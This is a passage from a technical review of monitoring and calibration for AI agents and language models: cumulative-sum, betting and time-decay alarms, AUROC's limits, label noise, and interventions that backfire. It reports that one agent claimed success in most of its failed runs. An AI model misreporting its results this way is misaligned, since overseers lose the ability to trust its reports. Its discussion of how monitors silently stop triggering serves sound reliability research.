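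| Step | Entropy | Tokens | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 150 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 250 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 180 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 300 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 280 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 260 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The alarm goes off at step 7, although no single step scored above 2.0. In successful runs the score averages zero, so the allowance lowers the total by 0.5 per step on average and keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Resetting the total to zero prevents low scores early in a run from offsetting high scores later. Without the reset, the total at step 7 would be 3.2, too low to set off the alarm.

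### Alarms for an agent that uses a computer

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies a cumulative sum to an agent that operates desktop programs using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. In 64 of the 71 failures it ended by claiming success, so its own reports were not a reliable way to identify failed runs.

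CURA, the monitor, adds up six signals:

- the number of tokens the agent writes
- how often its recent reasoning includes phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step is in duration, length and effect on the screen, compared with successful steps of the same type
- how much the next screen differs from a prediction
- how widely the run spreads its visits over different screens
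- how little the screens differ from earlier ones

These signals describe the agent's behaviour, so they aren't strictly uncertainty signals, but the method works the same way for both. Kumar and colleagues also tried token log-probabilities and found that they predicted failure no better than the length of the run did.

The threshold was set using the fixed-sequence testing procedure from *Learn then Test*. The procedure was applied to successful runs, with false alarms counted as errors, so it required no failed runs. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test on held-out runs.

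| Limit on false alarms | False alarm rate | Failures caught | Median lead | False alarm rate, held out | Failures caught, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 14.0% | 56% |

The false alarm rates in the second column come from replaying the thresholds on the successful runs used for calibration. They correspond to 7, 19 and 46 of all 290 successes, although the method calls for fitting the signals on some runs and setting the threshold on others. For the held-out figures, which are a fairer test, Kumar and colleagues randomly divided the successes into three parts, used one to fit the signals, one to set the threshold and one to measure false alarms, and repeated this 200 times. The average false alarm rates stayed within the limits, and the monitor caught slightly fewer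 failures.

The lead is the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run. It gets shorter as the limit loosens and the threshold drops. A lower threshold can't delay the alarm in any run, but it catches additional failures, and most of those have few steps left when the alarm goes off. The median failed run lasted 23 steps, so any failure caught 31 steps before the end came from a longer run than that. A long lead doesn't mean the alarm came before the mistake, since an agent can delete the wrong file at step 5 and carry on until step 60.

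The counts behind the table can help in choosing between the limits. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% catches 10 more failures and adds 12 false alarms, which is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a failure is at least 1.2 times the harm of a false alarm. Raising it from 10% to 20% catches 13 more failures and adds 27 false alarms, so the benefit has to be at least 2.1 times the harm. These ratios assume that four in five runs succeed, as they did here.

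Much simpler alarms did nearly as well under the strictest limit. Kumar and colleagues used the same method to calibrate an alarm based only on a cumulative sum of output tokens. At the 5% limit, it caught 19 failures, compared with 20 for the full monitor, which uses all six signals. At the 20% limit, the full monitor caught 43, an alarm that always went off at step 26 caught 33, and the token sum caught 27.

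The monitor works best on long, repetitive failures. At the 10% limit, it caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the document editor and media player. Those runs mostly ended quickly, with nothing unusual in the agent's behaviour before it claimed success. When a stronger model, claude-opus-5, took over the planning, the false alarm rate at the same threshold tripled.

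### Thresholds that change during the task

Some signals rise and fall even when a task is going well. A robot arm's risk score may be higher while the arm grasps an object than while it moves through open space, so a threshold that suits grasping may be too high for the rest of the task.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tests thresholds that vary during a run. Its monitor has a detector, which scores the risk visible in the current camera images, and a predictor, which scores the risk after the robot's next planned movements. Each has its own threshold curve, set using held-out successful runs.

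The obvious way to draw the curve is to divide each run into 100 points and take, say, the 95th percentile of successful scores at each point. But this allows 5% of successful runs to cross at every point, and the false alarms add up over the run as before. The alternative is to set the height of the whole curve at once. With μⱼ as the average score at point j and mⱼ as a measure of how much successful runs vary there, each successful run i gets a single number for its largest excess over the average:

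Rᵢ = maxⱼ (sᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / mⱼ

If q is the 95th percentile of these numbers, the threshold at point j is μⱼ + q·mⱼ. The threshold still rises and falls with a normal run, but about 95% of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated tasks with two robot models, OpenVLA and π₀. They averaged their results over five target false alarm rates from 5% to 25%, so the average target was 15%. Their published accuracy and timing scores for the detector imply these rates:

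| Robot model | Threshold set | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | at each point | 70% | 94% |
| OpenVLA | on whole runs | 21% | 70% |
| π₀ | at each point | 28% | 86% |
| π₀ | on whole runs | 3% | 71% |

With OpenVLA, thresholds set at each point triggered on most of the successful runs. Whole-run thresholds came much closer to the target but missed it by 6 points in one direction and 12 in the other. Liu and colleagues say their version has no finite-sample guarantee because it uses a percentile of the calibration runs without correcting for sample size.

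A threshold that depends on progress also requires estimating how far along a run is, because the run's length isn't known in advance. The system divides the current step by the average length of successful runs. If a run goes on longer than that average, the system keeps using the final threshold. Even this rough estimate helped. When Liu and colleagues aligned the OpenVLA runs by step number instead of by progress, whole-run thresholds caught only 54% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 24%.

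The full monitor raises an alarm if either the detector or the predictor does, which increases false alarms further. In one test with OpenVLA, the detector and predictor each had a target false alarm rate of 15%. Of the 75 successful runs, the detector triggered on 14 and the predictor on 13, but at least one of them triggered on 21, or 28%. If each alarm keeps its rate within a limit α, the combined rate can reach 2α. A team that wants 15% overall can set each alarm's target to 7.5%, or calibrate the combined alarm on whole runs. It should also check whether both alarms are worth having. In this test, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures, and adding the detector caught 4 more but added 8 false alarms.

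### Betting on the next warning sign

A threshold set on whole runs works only if future runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. A cumulative sum has more chances to reach its threshold in 200 steps than in 20. Under certain conditions, betting methods provide a limit that holds no matter how often the system checks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use a set of yes-or-no rules that either flag a step (X = 1) or don't (X = 0). A typical rule flags the step if the agent has repeated at least eight failed actions in the last 50 steps. A rule could equally flag every step whose entropy is above some value. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at every step that the rules will flag it. After t steps, the gambler has

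Eₜ = ∏ exp(λXₛ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ)), multiplied over steps s = 1 to t

where λ sets the size of the bets and p₀ is the highest rate of flags expected in a successful run. If the chance of a flag is exactly p₀, the average of the numerator equals the denominator, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If the chance is lower, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality then says that the gambler's money has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. The system can therefore check after every step and raise an alarm once Eₜ reaches 1/α.

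In their experiment, Chen and colleagues set p₀ to 0.78, λ to about 0.328 and α to 0.01, so the alarm goes off at £100. A flagged step multiplies the gambler's money by 1.065 and an unflagged step multiplies it by 0.768. Even if the rules flag every step, reaching £100 takes 73 steps, and one unflagged step cancels out about four flagged ones.

The logarithm of Eₜ is also a cumulative sum, but it never resets to zero. It takes 42 flagged steps to offset ten unflagged steps at the start of a run, so this rule is slow to catch an agent that starts well and then gets stuck. Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting rule, which had a false alarm rate of 9.7% when the limit was set at 10%. It raised alarms earlier than their cumulative sum but caught fewer failures.

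Chen and colleagues tested their method on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, using bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on 120 others. The method stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 13.6%.

That is far above the 1% that α alone would suggest. The 1% limit applies only if the average chance of a flag, given what has happened so far, stays at or below p₀ throughout a successful run. Chen and colleagues allowed 10% of successful runs to break this condition, which raises the limit to 11%. Their guarantee also has terms for estimating p₀ from a limited sample and for how much the learned rules depend on particular training runs. With only 34 successes in the training data, the simplified form of their bound can't go below 36% at 95% confidence, even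 if the rules are perfectly stable. The test sample is also too small to show how well the method works, since 3 false alarms in 22 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 32%.

Two of the stopped runs show how the rules can mislead. One agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file, and failed. By step 19, the other had changed the file permissions it was supposed to fix, and it would have succeeded. The rules flagged every step of both runs, so the evidence against them was identical and the alarm went off at step 73 in each.

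### Memory measured in steps or in seconds

The methods so far add or multiply once per step, however long the step takes. Other monitors let old evidence fade with elapsed time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, examines one whose score rises when a coding agent's actions fail and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. The alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7.

A stripped-down version that Modgil also tested is easier to follow. If Δt seconds have passed since the last action, the new score is

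s = min(1, s_old · 2^(−Δt/150) + 0.15e)

where e is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise. With 1.5 seconds between actions, the score keeps 99.3% of its value from one action to the next, so five errors in a row are enough to set off the alarm. Once the score reaches 1, it takes about 50 actions without an error to fall below 0.7. With 60 seconds between actions, the score keeps only 76% of its value each time. It then levels off at 0.62 even if every action fails, and the alarm can never go off.

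Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions through the full monitor, changing only the time between actions:

| Time between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

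The agent takes the same actions in every row. A team that sets the threshold with a fast model and then switches to a slower one, or adds a person who approves each action, could stop the monitor from triggering without noticing.

Modgil timed five runs of an agent built on gpt-5.4-mini and found a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, which is fast enough to set off the alarm constantly. The first version of the paper presented this result as typical of coding agents. The second version corrects this by limiting the claim to the agent tested. It also reports that a commercial coding agent with larger models acted more slowly and never drove the score to its maximum in its shorter sessions.

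A cumulative sum that subtracted an allowance of 0.10 per action gave the same alarms at every speed, but about 26 per run. Errors made up between 9% and 64% of actions, so in nearly every run the total rose faster than the allowance could reduce it. Counting in steps makes a monitor's behaviour independent of speed, but somebody still has to set the allowance and threshold using successful runs.

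Modgil also tried raising an alarm only when the score rises past 0.7, and not again until it falls below 0.5. This reduced the alarms to at most three per run, but it can't help when the agent is so slow that the score never reaches 0.7. The alarms also didn't come where people wanted them. In the one run with human labels, at least two annotators agreed on nine points for an intervention. The four triggers of this general type that Modgil tested matched only two of the nine, and both matches came from a trigger that was on for much of the run.

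A monitor that counts in steps can still depend on elapsed time through its inputs. One of CURA's six signals includes the duration of each step, so a slower server could raise the total even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A team can leave durations out of the signal, or record them and set the threshold again when they change.

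## Why does a good AUROC not show that a threshold will work?

AUROC measures a signal over all possible thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong outputs caught against the false alarm rate, so it equals the average share caught over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. In half of that range, the system triggers on more than half of the correct outputs, which few applications could tolerate.

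Suppose two signals, X and Y, each score the uncertainty of the same 100 outputs, 80 correct and 20 wrong. X ranks 16 of the wrong outputs as more uncertain than every correct one and the other 4 as less uncertain than every correct one. Y ranks all 20 wrong outputs as more uncertain than 64 of the correct ones and less uncertain than the other 16. AUROC is the share of the 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one correct output in which the wrong output has the higher signal. That is 16 × 80 = 1,280 pairs for X and 20 × 64 = 1,280 pairs for Y, so both signals have an AUROC of 0.80.

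| Outputs accepted | Errors with X | Accepted-error rate with X | Errors with Y | Accepted-error rate with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| 64 | 4 | 6.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 84 | 4 | 4.8% | 20 | 23.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |

No threshold on X meets a 2% limit, because any threshold that accepts outputs accepts the four confident errors first, and the error rate among accepted outputs never falls below 4.8%. A threshold on Y can accept 64 outputs without an error. With a 5% limit, X is the better signal because it allows 84 outputs to be accepted, compared with 67 for Y.

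Which signal is cheaper to use also depends on the cost of a missed error. If a review costs £5, the best policy with Y is usually to review 36 outputs for £180, which catches every error. With X, reviewing 16 outputs costs £80 and misses 4 errors. If each missed error costs £20, the total for X is £160, so X is cheaper. If each costs £500, the cheapest policy with X is to review everything for £500, while Y still costs £180.

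AUROC can hide such differences only when the two ROC curves cross. Otherwise, one signal catches at least as many errors as the other at every false alarm rate, so it is at least as good at any threshold and its AUROC is at least as high. The curves of X and Y cross at a false alarm rate of 20%, below which X catches 80% of the errors and Y catches none, and above which Y catches them all.

### Errors among the most confident answers

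Small language models can produce the pattern of signal X. Phillips and colleagues tested four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions rewritten to need open answers (MedicalQA). They compared three entropy-based signals, namely mean negative log-likelihood, semantic entropy and the semantic entropy probe, with a correctness probe that reads the model's activations before it answers. They also combined the correctness probe with each of the others by logistic regression. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

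| Model | Base error rate | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.8% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.7% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Qwen's semantic entropy had a good AUROC of 0.844. However, many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy at or near zero, meaning that the ten samples nearly all agreed, and some of those answers were wrong. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts the whole group at zero, including its errors.

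The correctness probe gave the answers in this group a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each had some information the other lacked. Phillips and colleagues trained the probe on about 700 labelled questions for each model and dataset.

Confident errors may come partly from the post-training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the paper's counts imply accepted-error rates of 2.6% to 3.9% for the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the post-trained ones. Coverage also rose, from 6–13% to 24–40%, because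 post-training made the models more confident overall.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models gave the same wrong answer every time in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. That drop can't be universal, since Phillips and colleagues measured AUROCs much higher than 0.51 on mostly post-trained models. One difference is that Huang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, 0.7 instead of 1, which makes a model's answers agree more often.

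They also tried five remedies that don't require retraining, including an entropy threshold. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. A system that must keep false alarms rare would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Two measures closer to deployment

Phillips and colleagues argue that studies should also report how well a threshold works, and use two measures for this. The first starts from the risk–coverage curve, which plots the accepted-error rate against coverage. With N outputs sorted from most to least confident, the area under the curve is

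AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the k most confident outputs) / k, summed over k = 1 to N

Even a perfect ranking has some area under the risk–coverage curve, because a system that accepts everything must accept the errors. The excess area (E-AURC) subtracts that area, so its best possible value is zero. E-AURC is 0.156 for signal X and 0.039 for Y. X does worse because its four confident errors count at every level of coverage. But E-AURC still averages over thresholds, so it favours Y even for a team that needs 84% coverage, where X has far fewer errors.

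The second measure, target calibration error (TCE), tests the thresholds themselves. For each target α between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues set the threshold on calibration data and measure the accepted-error rate R(α) on test data. TCE is the average of |R(α) − α| over the targets. A rate 5 points below the target raises TCE as much as one 5 points above, although only the second breaks the limit.

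Gemma's results on TriviaQA resemble the example of X and Y. Semantic entropy and the correctness probe had the same AUROC, 0.752, but thresholds on semantic entropy missed their targets by an average of 21.5 percentage points (a TCE of 0.215), compared with 7.4 for the probe (a TCE of 0.074). These figures are imprecise because each test set had about 150 questions. The bootstrap standard deviation of semantic entropy's TCE was 0.149.

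Ministral got half of the BioASQ questions wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, the highest of any signal or combination tested, but no entropy-based signal brought the error rate among accepted answers to 15% or less at useful coverage, because too many of the answers with the lowest signal values were wrong. When Phillips and colleagues set a threshold for a strict target, the error rate on the test data was well above that target.

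Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered the error rate among the most confident answers, so the actual rates followed the targets more closely. The AUROC fell to 0.791, but E-AURC improved from 0.132 to 0.114 and TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. A team that chose by AUROC would have picked semantic entropy alone, which did worse on both deployment measures, though differences this small could be due to chance.

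The table shows averages over the four models. The last row is calculated from the published results for each model.

| Signal | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA TCE | BioASQ AUROC | BioASQ TCE | MedicalQA AUROC | MedicalQA TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.646 | 0.189 | 0.662 | 0.278 | 0.622 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.083 | 0.723 | 0.189 | 0.610 | 0.551 |
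| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.084 | 0.760 | 0.109 | 0.702 | 0.411 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.061 | 0.721 | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.491 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 0.839 | 0.053 | 0.744 | 0.156 | 0.691 | 0.494 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the correctness probe generally helps, and name semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Combining the two there gave a slightly lower AUROC and a higher TCE than semantic entropy alone. They attribute this to how difficult the questions were. The models got 77% to 83% of them wrong, which makes the correctness probe harder to calibrate.

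In a second exception, adding the probe to semantic entropy on BioASQ also lowered the average AUROC and raised the average TCE. The whole increase in TCE came from Qwen, whose TCE rose from 0.197 to 0.389, while the average for the other three models hardly changed. The evidence for adding the probe is therefore strongest on TriviaQA and for signals that take less compute.

Gemma's results on MedicalQA show that a good AUROC can mean little when most answers are wrong. The combined signal had an AUROC of 0.789, the highest for any model on that dataset, but a TCE of 0.657. When a threshold accepts nothing, Phillips and colleagues use the base error rate in place of R(α). The base error rate was about 83% and the average target was 17.5%, so accepting nothing at every target would give a TCE of roughly 0.657. This matches the reported value, so the system apparently accepted no answers at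 any target up to 30%.

### Ranking network configurations

An uncertainty signal can help people decide what to review first without giving a threshold for automatic approval. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) studies a model with 8 billion parameters that turns a network operator's request into a command for a switch. Small mistakes in these commands matter. For example, two commands in the paper differ by one digit, but one allows ten devices on a port and the other allows one.

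They sampled up to 30 commands for each of 198 requests, many of them deliberately vague, and computed the entropy over the distinct commands. They divided this entropy by its maximum to get an uncertainty U between 0 and 1, and used 1 − U as the confidence. The four test conditions differed in how much extra information the model received. The model got 67% of commands right when it received a template of the command, but only 20% to 23% in each of the other three conditions.

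Uncertainty ranked the riskier translations higher. With 30 samples, the area under the risk–coverage curve was 26% to 27% smaller than with a random ranking in the first three conditions, and 45% smaller with the template. In the condition without extra information, however, this still implies an average error rate of about 59% among accepted translations across all levels of coverage. The rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy were modest in the first three conditions, between −0.25 and −0.40.

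The confidence values were far from the actual accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.56 to 0.59 in those three conditions. Alsamarneh and Alhussein conclude that an operator can send the most uncertain commands for review, up to the number staff can handle. They say an absolute threshold for an automated go/no-go decision would need better calibration.

Better calibration alone might not be enough, because rescaling the scores doesn't improve their ranking. As Alsamarneh and Alhussein point out, sample agreement can't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the commands on which all the samples agree are wrong more often than the application allows, no threshold on sample agreement will be strict enough.

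### When the labels are wrong

AUROC also depends on which outputs are labelled correct, and researchers often generate these labels automatically. The two commands that differ by one digit have a similarity of 0.933 out of 1 on a standard measure of word overlap, so a labelling rule based on overlap would probably count the wrong command as correct. Alsamarneh and Alhussein required an exact match for this reason.

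Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what labelling errors do to AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the signal, their equation simplifies to

measured AUROC = ½ + (A − ½)(a + b − 1)

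If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74, and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so a large enough test still ranks the signals in the right order.

Labelling errors that are related to the signal can change the order. Suppose a signal measures only the length of an answer, and half of the 80 correct answers and half of the 20 wrong ones are long. Its AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling rule then marks 10 of the long correct answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.62, although the signal still carries no information about errors.

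Santilli and colleagues found this bias in practice when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling correctness, using four datasets and four models. The probability of the whole answer, uncorrected for length, depends strongly on how long the answer is. Several measures of overlap with a reference answer also give lower scores to longer answers. Answer length, used as an uncertainty signal, was competitive with real signals when the correctness labels were based on such measures, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

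Training a signal on biased labels can also give it the same bias. A probe trained on overlap-based labels correlated at −0.7 with answer length, while one trained on a judge's labels had a correlation of about zero.

To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between the language-model judge and people. It was 0 for a common overlap rule, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5. Such cut-offs can fail this way by giving nearly every answer the same label.

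*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also finds substantial disagreement between overlap measures and language-model judges. It tests how often each uncertainty method can rank in the top three if someone picks the labelling rule that favours it most.

A judge can also be biased, for instance if the same model helps to compute the uncertainty signal. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. In a check of 300 examples, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that its judge accepted a wrong answer or an abstention as correct only once, but rejected 25 correct answers. A judge that is too strict makes the accepted-error rate look higher than it is, which reduces coverage, while a lenient judge would make an unsafe threshold look safe.

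### From AUROC to accuracy

In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) warned that AUROC can be a poor guide to decisions. He compared 11 systems that score whether a generated text is faithful to its source, using nine datasets. To measure accuracy on each dataset, he fitted Platt scaling on the other eight and used a threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled score. ANLI had the highest average AUROC (0.815) and Q2 the third highest (0.807), but Q2 ranked first on accuracy (75.0%) and ANLI second (74.0%).

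AUROC and accuracy were much further apart in some individual results. On SummEval, a set of summaries, one system had an AUROC of 0.772 but an accuracy of 21.3%. Much of the disagreement comes from using thresholds on datasets they weren't set on. When Opitz fitted and tested the thresholds on the same dataset, the average accuracy over all systems rose from 64.0% to 72.3%, and AUROC agreed somewhat better with accuracy.

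Accuracy can mislead too. On one dataset, BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, ranked last by AUROC but second by accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.8%, the same as that of three other systems, probably because about 90% of the texts belonged to one class and all four systems gave every text the same label. BLEU's AUROC of 0.493 was the better guide, because BLEU couldn't tell faithful texts from unfaithful ones.

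### What AUROC is good for

A team can use AUROC before it knows what errors and reviews will cost. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses it to measure ranking without a threshold or calibrated probabilities. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) similarly argues for looking at the whole curve when nobody is ready to choose a threshold.

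A team can also use AUROC to reject weak signals quickly. If a signal's AUROC is close to 0.5 on reliable labels from the application, the team can normally discard it without working out any costs. In theory, such a signal could still be useful. If it ranked 10 of the 20 wrong outputs as the most uncertain and the other 10 as the least uncertain, its AUROC would be 0.5, but reviewing the top 10 would catch half of the errors without a false alarm. Plotting the ROC curve would reveal such a case.

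AUROC can help narrow the choice of uncertainty signal. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested signals on calls to software functions, using eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. On the four main tasks combined, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy over ten samples. A team could drop semantic entropy at this stage, because it shows no advantage that would justify generating ten extra answers.

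The test data should contain the same mixture of tasks as the application, because a single threshold has to work on the pooled scores from all of them. The AUROC for the mixture isn't the average of the AUROCs for the separate tasks, because it also compares wrong outputs from one task with correct outputs from another. In Ye and colleagues' results, the average negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.74 on each of two tasks but 0.71 on the two together, though that difference is small compared with the standard errors.

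Once only a few signals remain, a team can compare their coverage at its own error limit, or their total cost at its own prices, and then test separately whether intervening improves the task. AUROC may not reflect the differences these checks find. When Ye and colleagues computed a signal only from the tokens that affect a function call's meaning, its AUROC hardly changed, but abstaining based on the signal became slightly more useful.

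## How can a correct alarm make the task result worse?

An alarm is correct if the task would have failed without an intervention. But the intervention may not rescue that task, and the same threshold also triggers interventions on some tasks that would have succeeded. If interventions spoil more tasks than they rescue, the system completes fewer tasks than it would with the alarm off.

### Recoveries and disruptions

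A team can measure this by running the same tasks with and without the intervention and counting the four possible outcomes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give figures for an agent that answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | 35 | 7 |
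| Succeeds without intervention | 11 | 47 |

Seven tasks succeeded only with the intervention (recoveries) and 11 succeeded only without it (disruptions), so the number of correct answers fell from 58 to 54.

Let p be the failure rate without the intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. Recoveries are then p·r of all tasks and disruptions are (1 − p)·d, so

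change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so the intervention helps when

p > d / (r + d)

In the table, p is 42%, r is 7/42 or 17%, and d is 11/58 or 19%. The agent's 42% failure rate was below the break-even rate of 53%, so the intervention did more harm than good. The condition has the same form as the cost rule, with r as the gain from intervening on a failing task and d as the loss from intervening on a successful one.

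The quality of the signal affects only part of r and d. Suppose 30% of tasks fail, and the alarm goes off on 90% of those and on 20% of the tasks that would succeed. If the intervention repairs 15% of the failing tasks it interrupts and spoils 60% of the successful ones, the change in success is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.044

That is a loss of 4.4 percentage points. Catching every failure at the same false alarm rate would reduce the loss by less than half a point. To break even, the system would need a false alarm rate below 10%, or an intervention that fixed more failures and ruined fewer correct results.

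The failure rate matters as much as the other two numbers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider every answer without new information, and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The table shows three cases from school maths problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

| Model and task | Wrong at first | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even | Change in accuracy |
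|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.3% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang warns that some of these changes can come from answer formats and token limits, which may also be why an 8-billion-parameter model got only 17% of school maths problems right at first.

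*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the same kind of count for edits to a model's activations, and notes that equal net gains can hide very different rates of repair and harm. In 100 tasks, a gain of 2 points might come from 2 recoveries and no disruptions, or from 22 recoveries and 20 disruptions.

### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the task will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks that weren't in its training data. When its estimate exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

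They tested both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with temperature-scaled ones, which makes four versions. Besides HotPotQA, they used GAIA and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
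| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Every version lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by at least about 26 points. GLM's score stayed the same at best. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it failed nearly all tasks without help.

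The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen is less certain. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for it, but the gain came from the best of four versions. If that p-value is uncorrected, correcting for four tests would raise it to 0.056. They describe the gain as directional evidence because it is smaller than 4 points, the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect.

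The critic also raises many false alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.94. In the run of 100 HotPotQA questions described above, it triggered at least three interventions on each of 78 questions, although only 42 failed without intervention. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of at least 62%. The AUROC comes from only 21 tasks and probably counts every step of a run as a separate sample. If so, long failing runs would contribute far more samples than runs that succeeded immediately.

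### Where the losses came from

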